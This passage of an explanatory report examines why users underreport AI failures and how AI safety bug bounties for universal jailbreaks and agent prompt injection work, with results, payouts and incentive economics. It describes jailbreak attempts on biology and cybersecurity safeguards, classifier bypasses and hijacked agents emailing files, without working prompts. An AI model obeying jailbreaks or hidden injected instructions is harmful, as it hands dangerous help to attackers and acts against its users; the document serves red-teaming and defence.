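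Reporting a drug reaction also differs from reporting a bad answer in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A doctor may have to find a form and fill in a patient's history, while a chatbot user can press a button under the answer. But doctors, unlike most chatbot users, have professional duties and medical training. The 94% therefore can't be used as an estimate for chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that people will report harm just because it is serious.

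### The reasons people give

Free riding is only one possible reason failures go unreported. People may also miss the failure, not know where to report it, find reporting too much work, expect no response, worry about privacy or fear losing their account.

Surveys of health workers provide plenty of evidence on these alternatives. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies. The table gives the share of studies that mentioned each reason for not reporting and the average share of respondents who gave it in those studies.

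| Reason for not reporting | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lack of time or motivation, or putting it off | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are already known to be safe | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Doubt that anyone can be sure the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No reporting form to hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
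| Fear of legal trouble | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

Lack of feedback looks unimportant in the first column, perhaps because many researchers didn't ask about it. In the studies where it came up, nearly three in ten respondents mentioned it.

The health workers' reason closest to free riding was the belief that one case adds nothing, but a free rider thinks the report would be useful and hopes somebody else will send it. García-Abeijon and colleagues used a list of reasons that goes back to a 1976 scheme by Inman. It has no separate entry for "I assumed a colleague would report it", so the surveys could easily have missed free riding. People may also prefer to tell a researcher that they were busy than that they left the report to someone else.

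Patients are a better comparison for ordinary chatbot users. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 relevant studies. Ten mentioned ignorance, which included failing to recognise a side effect and not knowing patients could report one. In the studies that measured it, between 10.8% and 72.6% of patients gave that reason. Six studies mentioned the effort of reporting, cited by 3.7% to 17.1% of patients. Some patients also thought reporting was the doctor's job, which is closer to free riding, although they may have been mistaken about who is responsible.

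Even among professionals, some under-reporting seems to come from not noticing the problem. In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 43 of the 55 people who had never reported a side effect said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one. But of the 77 who had reported at least once, only 39 said they always did so when they suspected a side effect, so the 43 may have overestimated how reliably they would report.

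Not knowing how to report is a separate problem. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite studies in which reporting increased after workshops and lectures. This is better evidence than survey answers because it shows a change in behavior after people received the information. But the increase faded over time. Doctors probably hadn't forgotten that the reporting system existed, so the training may have worked partly as encouragement.

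The hospital's AI scribe helps narrow down the causes because its feedback form was in the app. Its doctors were also better placed than most chatbot users to notice an error, because they had just been in the appointment that the draft described. Yet 88% of them never sent a written comment. Some may have had no serious errors to report. The effort plausibly deterred the rest, since a doctor who has corrected the note has already protected that patient and has another waiting.

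Chatbot users also notice many faults that they don't report through the product. Liu and colleagues found that complaints are common in the conversation itself. Users who complain there may believe that the developer will see it, as Allan Brooks did, or may only want a better answer.

There is less evidence about privacy and fear. Agarwal and Nene suggest that privacy worries discourage people from reporting AI incidents, but they didn't measure the effect. In the few studies of health workers that reported on confidentiality, an average of 13.4% mentioned it. A chatbot user may have more to lose, because the report can include the whole conversation. Fear of suspension is plausible mainly for people who have deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, not for someone like a parent who asked about a painkiller and broke no rule.

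### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes would produce the same low number of reports, so a developer can't identify the cause from the number alone. They could learn more by changing one thing at a time for a randomly chosen group of users.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Free riding | Users who notice a flaw report it more often after learning that nobody else has |
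| Not noticing | Experts find many errors in conversations where the user showed no sign of doubt, and reports rise when the product shows users how to check an answer |
| Not knowing where to report | Users complain in the chat or on social media, and reports rise when a message points to the button |
| Effort | Many users start the form and give up, and a shorter form gets more of them to the end |
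| Expecting no response | Users who receive a reply to one report are more likely to send another than users who don't |
| Privacy | Reports rise when users can send one answer without the rest of the conversation, especially on medical or personal subjects |
| Fear of suspension | A promise not to suspend accounts increases reports from people who test the model, but not from those who met a flaw by chance |

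A shorter form would get free riders to report more too, so telling users that nobody else has reported the flaw is a better test of free riding. But that message might increase reports by making the flaw seem more important. To check, the developer could tell a third group that the flaw is serious, without mentioning other reports, and compare the results.

The order of the steps also limits how much each cause can explain. Suppose again that 1,000 parents receive the wrong dose and 50 check the packet. If five of them report the mistake, 995 failures go unreported, 950 of them because the parents never saw the mistake. Even if the other 45 who checked were all free riding, that would explain less than 5% of the unreported failures. These numbers are invented, but whenever most users miss a flaw, free riding can explain only a small part of underreporting in the first sense.

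Free riding could still explain most of the missing reports that matter for fixing the error. The 950 parents who didn't see the error can't report it, so any further reports have to come from the 45 who noticed it but stayed silent, unless the developer helps more people to notice. If all 50 parents who noticed had stayed silent because each expected another to write, free riding would have left the dose uncorrected.

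### What happened when Chinese Wikipedia lost contributors

Large and small groups usually differ in ways other than size, so it is hard to test whether free riding increases with group size by comparing them. A block on Wikipedia in mainland China provided a better test, because it suddenly cut off many users of the Chinese-language edition while contributors elsewhere could carry on as before.

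*Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found that the remaining contributors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, although according to the theory they should have done more to make up for the missing ones. The paper explains the drop by social benefits, meaning that people get more enjoyment from contributing when they have more people to contribute for and with.

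The details favour a social explanation for the fall in contributions after the block. *Dividing the Chinese Wikipedia* notes that larger falls were associated with having a user or talk page, where editors communicate, and with having collaborators who had been blocked. An altruist who cared only about readers would also have contributed less, because fewer people could read each edit. But a loss of readers would have given editors less reason to write whether or not they had a talk page.

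Zhang's business school, HKUST (2011), wrote that free-rider theory can't explain why people contribute when millions of others could. This is slightly overstated, because self-interest can still produce a few contributions in a very large group. But it can't easily explain why so many people edit Wikipedia, or why they stop when their fellow editors disappear.

The finding counts against a general rule that people contribute less when the audience is larger, but it doesn't follow that chatbot users will report more as their numbers grow. Wikipedia's editors can see each other's work, argue about it and be thanked for it. A parent who reports a wrong dose from a private chat never meets the other parents, and often doesn't learn whether the report made any difference. Chatbot users who file reports get few of the social benefits that Zhang and Zhu describe, so free riding may be a bigger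 problem for chatbots than it was for Chinese Wikipedia.

### How far the theory gets

The theory of free riding correctly predicts that most people won't report and that a few people will submit a large share of the reports. One doctor wrote almost a third of the comments on the AI scribe, and a handful of submitters contributed most of the entries in the AI Incident Database. But the same pattern would appear if most people had nothing to report, didn't know how to report it or were too busy, so it gives little reason to prefer free riding to these other explanations.

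The evidence for free riding's more distinctive predictions is weak or points the other way. The volunteer's dilemma predicts that people are more likely to report something when few others have seen it. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is rare, so a doctor who sees a case has less reason to assume that many colleagues are reporting the same thing, yet Canadian doctors reported only 4% of cases. This is not decisive evidence against the theory, because the doctors may have thought that the danger was already well known and that another report would add little. The Wikipedia result more directly contradicts the simple prediction about group size, but it comes from a setting where contributors have much more contact with each other.

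Users probably fail to report wrong answers that look right mainly because they don't notice the errors. For faults they do notice, there is better evidence that they don't know about the reporting system or are put off by the effort than that they are free riding. Most of that evidence, however, comes from what health workers and patients say about themselves. Fear is more likely to explain why jailbreak testers don't report failures than why ordinary users don't.

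Free riding may still help explain why such small obstacles stop people from reporting. If the parent stood to gain £1,000 from the repair, a confusing menu or a two-minute form would hardly matter. But nearly all the gain goes to other people, so being slightly busy, worried about privacy or doubtful that anyone will read the report is reason enough to close the window. On this view, effort and free riding are parts of the same explanation, and there may be no clear answer to which one caused a missing report.

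Free-rider theory therefore explains well how weak the private incentive to report is, but it doesn't reliably predict how many reports a developer will receive. It also can't show that users report too little for their own collective good, because that depends on how many people can recognise the flaw and whether the developer reads the reports.

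## What jailbreak bounties pay for and what they have found

The largest rewards for AI safety flaws go to people who search for universal jailbreaks, especially ones that draw out information about biological weapons. A parent who reported a wrong painkiller dose would almost certainly not earn a bounty. Few people would search for universal jailbreaks unpaid, so Anthropic and OpenAI offer tens of thousands of dollars for a success. Their terms keep most of the process secret.

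### From application to repair

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes how testers take part. Applicants fill in a form, and those Anthropic accepts receive an invitation through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms. After they sign a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic gives them a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of its most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

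The free access saves testers the price of thousands of requests. Testers also get permission to ask questions that would normally break Anthropic's rules, but only for the authorised testing. A later section covers protection for people who test without an invitation.

Developers measure whether a jailbreak is "universal" by testing it on a fixed set of questions. For the 2024 round, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defined a universal jailbreak as one that got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI asks for a single prompt that works on every question, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering its moderation system. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five.

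The prize is harder to win when a jailbreak has to work on more questions. If a jailbreak works on 90% of questions, and success on one doesn't affect the next, it has a 35% chance of passing a ten-question test and a 59% chance of passing a five-question one. The 2026 test was easier in that respect, though its questions may have been harder and the model better protected.

A grader then has to judge the quality of the answers, since a jailbroken model may produce confident text that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic scores answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric, pays on a sliding scale and reserves the decision for itself. A tester with no training in biology may have little idea whether a submission will earn the full reward or nothing.

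Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak. Under both sets of OpenAI terms, only the first complete success earned the full prize. A tester who found a different jailbreak a day later could have received only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, even though OpenAI would have needed to block both.

After a tester submits a successful jailbreak, the developer can retrain its classifiers to recognise it. The tester needs Anthropic's consent to publish the jailbreak, even after it is fixed, while Anthropic may store, use and publish the submitted data indefinitely.

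### Larger rewards for a small set of flaws

Anthropic more than doubled its top reward between August 2024 and March 2026, but narrowed its scope. The 2024 round covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next round, announced in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), left out cybersecurity, and the 2026 terms focus on biological threats. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, announced a separate HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5.

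Other developers started later or don't pay for jailbreaks at all. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no such bounty. OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5 bounty in August 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and changed the bounty from a contest with a closing date to a continuing private programme.

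OpenAI also has a public programme for other safety flaws, launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing websites or sending messages. Google's programme is similar in scope, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Who can take part |
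|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards, for weapons or cybersecurity | $15,000 | Invited applicants |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers, for weapons | $25,000 | Invited applicants |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Universal jailbreak that answers set biology questions in detail | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, under a confidentiality agreement |
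| OpenAI, August 2025 | One prompt that answers ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 for the first; $10,000 for the first team to need several prompts | Vetted applicants, under a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | One prompt that answers five biology questions | $25,000 for the first | Vetted applicants, under a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants, under a confidentiality agreement |
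| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacking of agents that works at least half the time, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Minimum of $250; no single top figure | The public |
| Google, 2026 | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of users' data, theft of a model; no policy-violating content or invented facts | $20,000 | The public |

The two public programmes mostly pay for flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs, in which an attacker crosses a clear boundary and harms an identifiable victim. For example, an attacker might hijack an agent and make it email somebody's files to a stranger. OpenAI pays even more for conventional security flaws, up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

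### What the testers found

Nobody won the full prize in Anthropic's 2024 round. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent, by its estimate, more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Some got answers to several questions, but none got all ten. However, this early version of the safeguards also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, which made it harder to jailbreak.

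Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless questions and invited the public to attack it in an eight-level challenge between 3 and 10 February 2025. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. That averages about $15 per hour across all participants' time, though the other 335 participants earned nothing.

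An earlier example in the theory of voluntary provision assumed that finding a universal jailbreak would take 800 hours. Finding one in the February challenge took more than four times as long.

The next detailed results were for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with new safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. In a public bounty, testers made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. They found no universal jailbreak. They did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, which were fairly simple and also had defensive uses. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

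The 1,000 hours are a better guide to how much testing was done than the 100,000 attempts. Testers made an attempt every 36 seconds on average, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. OpenAI has published less about what its biology bounties found. Its July 2026 announcement gave the new reward but no results from earlier rounds.

### How much an unclaimed prize can prove

A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the February 2025 challenge. The chance that they find none in t hours is

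e^(−t/3,700).

Safeguards no stronger than the ones the public broke in 2025 would survive a 1,000-hour test 76% of the time, and the 3,000 hours of the 2024 round 44% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than one success per 3,700 hours, a developer would need about 11,000 hours of testing without a success.

The calculation wrongly treats every hour as equally productive. In a few days, experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got further than bounty participants did in 1,000 hours. Within a few hours, the institute jailbroke the launch version of Fable 5 for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to agents that carried out several harmful steps, although it didn't complete a long attack. The institute warned against using those times to judge how strong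 the safeguards were, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods.

A prize can also go unclaimed because someone who found a jailbreak kept it to use or sell, or refused to sign an agreement that forbids publication. The most dangerous people have the least reason to apply. An unclaimed prize is therefore evidence only of what the participants were able and willing to submit, for the reward offered and against the version of the safeguards they tested.

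It also covers only the kind of flaw the prize was for. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, offered to trusted organisations. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

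Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. That is a good reason to think the bypass gave attackers little, and nobody had shown it to be universal. But even a perfectly run bounty for universal jailbreaks could have left the government unaware of a narrow one that it would find alarming.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests from other users during routine coding. Anthropic thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it aims for its own testers and partners to find the serious ones first.

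Claimed jailbreaks, like unclaimed prizes, can mislead people about a model's safety. In June 2026 Anthropic rejected a researcher's public claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. The company concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. 0DIN, a bounty programme independent of the developers, announced that it had 11 jailbreaks for the model before the one that made headlines, but that count doesn't show how dangerous the answers were.

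Anthropic and several other companies have since begun to draft a common scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak's score depends on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of task it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

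A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon bypass would presumably rank low on this scale, while "two task-specific jailbreaks" could describe anything from trivial to severe.

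### Gray Swan's open contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests that are much easier to enter than the developers' private bounties. Participants in its online Arena compete for prize money by trying to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the redesigned Arena, which opened on 20 October 2026 along with the company's largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the competition's $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

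The contest was about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for these tests so that a hijacked agent can't do real damage. It also requires a person to direct every AI agent a contestant uses, and bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

A shared prize fund reduces free riding among developers because the sponsors split the cost of finding flaws. Bounties that developers run individually don't reduce it. Even with a shared fund, whether every developer learns of every flaw depends on what the organiser passes on.

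Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. When the Arena opened in September 2024, most of its targets were chatbots. Contestants broke some models within minutes, and skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at it. Developers have since strengthened their models, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than persuading a chatbot to give a forbidden answer.

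The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, counted by membership in its online chat group. Fredrikson said it had stayed at that size only because Gray Swan worked hard to keep people interested. Membership is a loose measure of participation, since people can stay in the group without testing anything. Fredrikson also has a business reason to stress how scarce good testers are, because Gray Swan sells developers access to them. But his account fits the bounty results, in which successful jailbreaks have come to require more time or expertise.

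Fredrikson still thinks that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has permanent challenges for beginners, certificates to show employers, and a way for the best participants to join paid testing projects. Some of those projects run in private arenas, where vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and may work on models that lack their usual safeguards.

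### Objections to the terms, and the developers' reasons

The forum review argues that developers should pay for reports of nearly any flaw that could cause substantial harm, unless the user is plainly at fault. This would include invented facts once they are so rare that internal testing no longer finds new ones, so the parent might eventually earn a reward for reporting the wrong dose. Google currently excludes invented facts and policy-violating content, and OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks.

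OpenAI's reason is that jailbreaks are hard to repair one at a time. The review quotes OpenAI calling them "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the company's public programme is for flaws with a clear set of repair steps and can't reward requests for general improvements. An engineer can stop a hijacked agent from sending files without the user's approval, but there may be no single change that fixes a jailbreak.

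Jailbreaks therefore fit badly into a programme designed for software bugs, but reports of them are still useful. A developer that knows about an unrepaired jailbreak can watch for its use, restrict access to the model or delay the next release. Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher severity rating for a jailbreak that can't be repaired soon. OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in biology, where the possible harm is greatest, so it seems to object only to paying for all jailbreaks.

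The requirement that hijacking work at least half the time is harder to defend on safety grounds. An attack that succeeds one time in ten doesn't qualify, but if 1,000 people's agents read the page that contains it, about 100 will be hijacked. The review calls the requirement far too strict, because even a flaw that rarely works can do great damage. The requirement does help OpenAI's reviewers check reports quickly. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, while one that works 1% of the time would need about 300 tries for a similar chance. A lower threshold for the most harmful outcomes would keep most of that advantage.

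Secrecy has a stronger justification. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, and publishing the test questions would tell attackers which information the developer considers most dangerous. But Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A tester who suspects that a rival's model has the same flaw can't share the jailbreak with that rival without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can still share the report, but the agreement makes it harder for the report to protect anyone other than Anthropic's users.

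Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether developers treat testers fairly. The review found that OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Its preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but it also considers whether too few people know about the programme or OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the number of submissions and the reasons for rejecting them. Ten submissions would suggest that hardly anyone was taking part, while 5,000 would suggest strict rules or many poor reports. The review recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed, which would also save testers from working on flaws that don't qualify.

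Newcomers face a different obstacle, because the private programmes choose people partly by their record. OpenAI's application asks for a name, an affiliation and experience. The lawyer from Melbourne might have had no experience to list before entering the Arena. Vetting makes sense when the test involves questions about biological weapons, and it also limits the number of submissions. In 2025 Anthropic said it was keeping the bounty invite-only so that it could give timely feedback. If each submission took half an hour to grade, one expert would need about six months to grade the 2,000 submissions to Fable 5's private bounty.

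The review suggests letting unproven applicants show their methods in a test environment without sensitive information, with a language model doing the first round of grading. Gray Swan's beginner challenges are already similar. They work well for testing attacks that hijack agents, since a simulated inbox contains nothing dangerous. For biology, a developer would have to write harmless practice questions that its safeguards treat like dangerous ones, and success on the practice questions might not carry over to the real ones.

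## How payment changes the number and quality of reports

Suppose 100 equally skilled testers compete for a $50,000 prize, which goes to the first to find a universal jailbreak, and there is a 20% chance that anyone finds one. Each tester's expected winnings are

$50,000 × 0.20 / 100 = $100.

A tester who spends 20 hours on the contest can therefore expect to earn an average of $5 an hour. That average is misleading, because each tester has a 1 in 500 chance of winning $50,000 and otherwise earns nothing.

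These numbers are invented, but searching for real jailbreaks may not pay much better. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of testing. At that rate, a $50,000 prize averages about $13.50 an hour across everyone searching. To average $100 an hour, the prize would have to be $370,000.

### Why the expected payment is so small

Paying only the first finder slightly reduces testers' expected winnings when success is rare, but reduces them much more when jailbreaks are easy to find. In the example, if the testers succeed or fail independently, each has about a 0.22% chance of success, and paying $50,000 to everyone who succeeded would raise a tester's expected winnings from $100 to $111. If weaker safeguards gave a 90% chance that somebody succeeds, the first-finder rule would cut expected winnings from $1,138 to $450. The rule saves the developer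 from paying repeatedly for the same jailbreak, but it discourages people from looking for a second, different one.

Ordinary software bounties have a similar problem with duplicates. Google closes a report if its own engineers had already found the flaw, and marks it as a duplicate if another outsider reported it first. Searchers can't check in advance whether a flaw is already known. If there is a 40% chance that somebody has already reported a $5,000 flaw, finding it is worth only $3,000 on average. AI tools probably increase that chance, since people who run the same tool on the same code tend to find the same flaws.

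The fear of being second makes people report quickly. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, describe a proposed auction in which the reward for a flaw rises steadily until someone claims it. Someone who finds the flaw early has a reason to wait for a higher payment, but risks losing the reward to someone who reports it first. Developers that raise their rewards every year or so also tempt people to wait, though less strongly.

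Graders' discretion reduces the expected payment further. If a tester thinks the grader has only an even chance of accepting a successful jailbreak as complete, the expected payment falls from $100 to $50, plus anything a partial success might earn. In July 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub replaced its reward ranges with fixed sums, from $250 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. GitHub (2026) said that ranges "create uncertainty for researchers" and extra work for its staff.

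The advertised maximum is also a poor guide to what people usually earn. By March 2026, OpenAI's security bounty had paid for 417 bugs, and its recent payments averaged $590.95, according to DIGIT.

### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

The best evidence that higher pay brings better reports comes from ordinary software security. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important targets stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at Google, covers 957 bugs found by 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024. The count excludes duplicates and reports that Google's reviewers did not classify as vulnerabilities.

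After the increase, the number of bugs rose by about 37%, from 35 to 48 a month. The average payment per bug rose much more, from $1,507 to $4,175, so Google's monthly spending almost quadrupled. Each additional bug cost Google roughly $11,500 in extra spending. Many of the additional bugs were more serious than the old ones; otherwise, the increase would have been a bad bargain. Bugs in the systems with the widest impact, which Google calls Tier 0, went from about one every three months to more than three a month.

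Wang and colleagues measured responsiveness by dividing the percentage increase in bugs by the percentage increase in the average payment. A value of 1 means that the number of bugs rose in proportion to pay. The categories in the table overlap.

| Type of bug | Additional bugs per month | Responsiveness to pay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
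| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 (widest impact) | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The last two intervals are very wide because such bugs are rare. Tier 0 bugs probably increased more than in proportion to pay, but the estimate of 7.24 is too uncertain for setting a budget. For reports of exceptional quality, the true value could easily be below 1. Reports of severe bugs were hardly more responsive to pay than bug reports in general. Tier describes the system under attack and severity describes the attack, so researchers may have moved to better-paid targets without finding attacks that were much more dangerous. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers Google's ordinary applications, fell by about half.

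A weakness of this measure is that the average payment depends on which bugs people happen to find as well as on Google's prices. In two other Google programmes, which did not raise their rewards, the average payment per bug still rose by 76%.

Wang and colleagues warn that the results do not prove that higher pay caused the increase. They tested whether the number of bugs jumped in July 2024, allowing for existing trends. For all bugs, the best estimate was a jump of ten a month, but the interval ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. For Tier 0 bugs, the estimated jump was a statistically significant 2.3 a month, which they consider the closest they have to causal evidence. The two comparison programmes showed no significant change for any type of bug.

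Google also launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in reports. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, although the increases in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remained. That check is also imperfect, because a large grant to some of the best researchers that December may have drawn them away from their usual bug hunting. The number of undiscovered bugs could also have changed.

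### Professional and incidental finders

After Google raised its rewards, about as many people sent in their first report each month as before, but a small group of these newcomers were unusually productive. Researchers who had taken part before the increase also found more of the most valuable bugs.

Wang and colleagues suggest there are two types of finder. Professional finders earn much of their income from security research and respond to higher pay. Incidental finders search as a hobby or come across a bug while using the product. They need enough payment to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising it further has little effect. This explanation fits the data, though the researchers inferred it from how many bugs people found and did not ask them about their motives.

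The parent with the painkiller packet is an incidental finder. If 50 parents notice the wrong dose, a $5 payment might persuade 20 of them to report it. Raising the payment to $500 might persuade 45, but the total paid would rise from $100 to $22,500, and the 25 extra reports would describe an error the developer already knows about.

A $500 reward could still be useful if it attracted professionals. A pharmacist might ask the model about 200 medicines in a day, for children of several weights, and find errors that no parent would notice. The reward would then pay for a deliberate search, and the developer might do better to hire the pharmacist directly. For ordinary users, who come across flaws by chance, a better reporting button would probably help more than a larger reward.

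### Why searchers move on

A developer that keeps paying the same people should expect them to find less over time. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. For each number of bugs k, they multiplied the probability that a searcher finds a kth bug by the total reward earned by then. Within one programme, this expected payoff was proportional to

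k^(−0.45).

By the tenth bug, the payoff within a single programme had fallen to about a third of its starting value. Later bugs tended to pay more, but the chance of finding them fell faster than the reward rose. Across all programmes, the payoff for the kth bug was proportional to k^0.19, so it rose by about half between the first bug and the tenth. Searchers thus had a good reason to move to another programme once they had found the bugs that suited their skills.

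Researchers seemed to leave existing programmes for new ones. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received one or two fewer reports on average. Doubling the number of researchers in a programme was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs, which suggests that different people find different bugs. But popular programmes may both attract more researchers and have more bugs, and the calculation of payoffs leaves out the time people spend searching.

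If jailbreak testers behave similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Gray Swan are partly competing for the same people's time, and a higher reward at one company could reduce testing at another. Jailbreak programmes may suffer less from falling returns, because each new model or classifier gives testers something new to attack. Maillart and colleagues recommend putting more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping successful ones, which is nearly the opposite of what bounties do when they accept only testers with a strong record.

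### When money discourages people

Payment could also reduce the number of reports by making people less willing to help for free, an effect known as crowding out. The idea owes much to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, which had a large trade in blood. He argued that payment made people less willing to give and attracted donors who had a reason to hide illness. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of payment.

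In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that very small payments lowered students' test scores, while larger ones raised them. They gave Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test and paid some of them for each correct answer. Students offered no payment per answer averaged about 28 correct answers. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per answer, about three US cents, averaged 23, and those offered one or three shekels averaged about 34.

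Gneezy and Rustichini also studied pairs of teenagers who collected money for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1% of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own funds, averaged 154 shekels, and pairs promised 10% averaged 219, still less than the unpaid pairs. Reporting a dangerous answer seems closer to collecting for charity than to taking an intelligence test, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

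Later research on blood donation has given Titmuss only limited support. In an experiment in Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered people about $7 to become blood donors. The offer reduced the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30% but had no significant effect among men. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of donors who were ineligible to give blood. A substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered no reward, much as bounty researchers move between programmes.

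These studies suggest that crowding out can happen but is far from inevitable. It is least likely to matter for universal jailbreaks, because few people search for them unpaid and the rewards are far larger than the three cents in Gneezy and Rustichini's study. Google's bounty programme also showed no sign of crowding out, since newcomers kept joining at about the same rate after it raised its rewards. But the programme already paid before the increase, so it can't show what happens when payment is first introduced.

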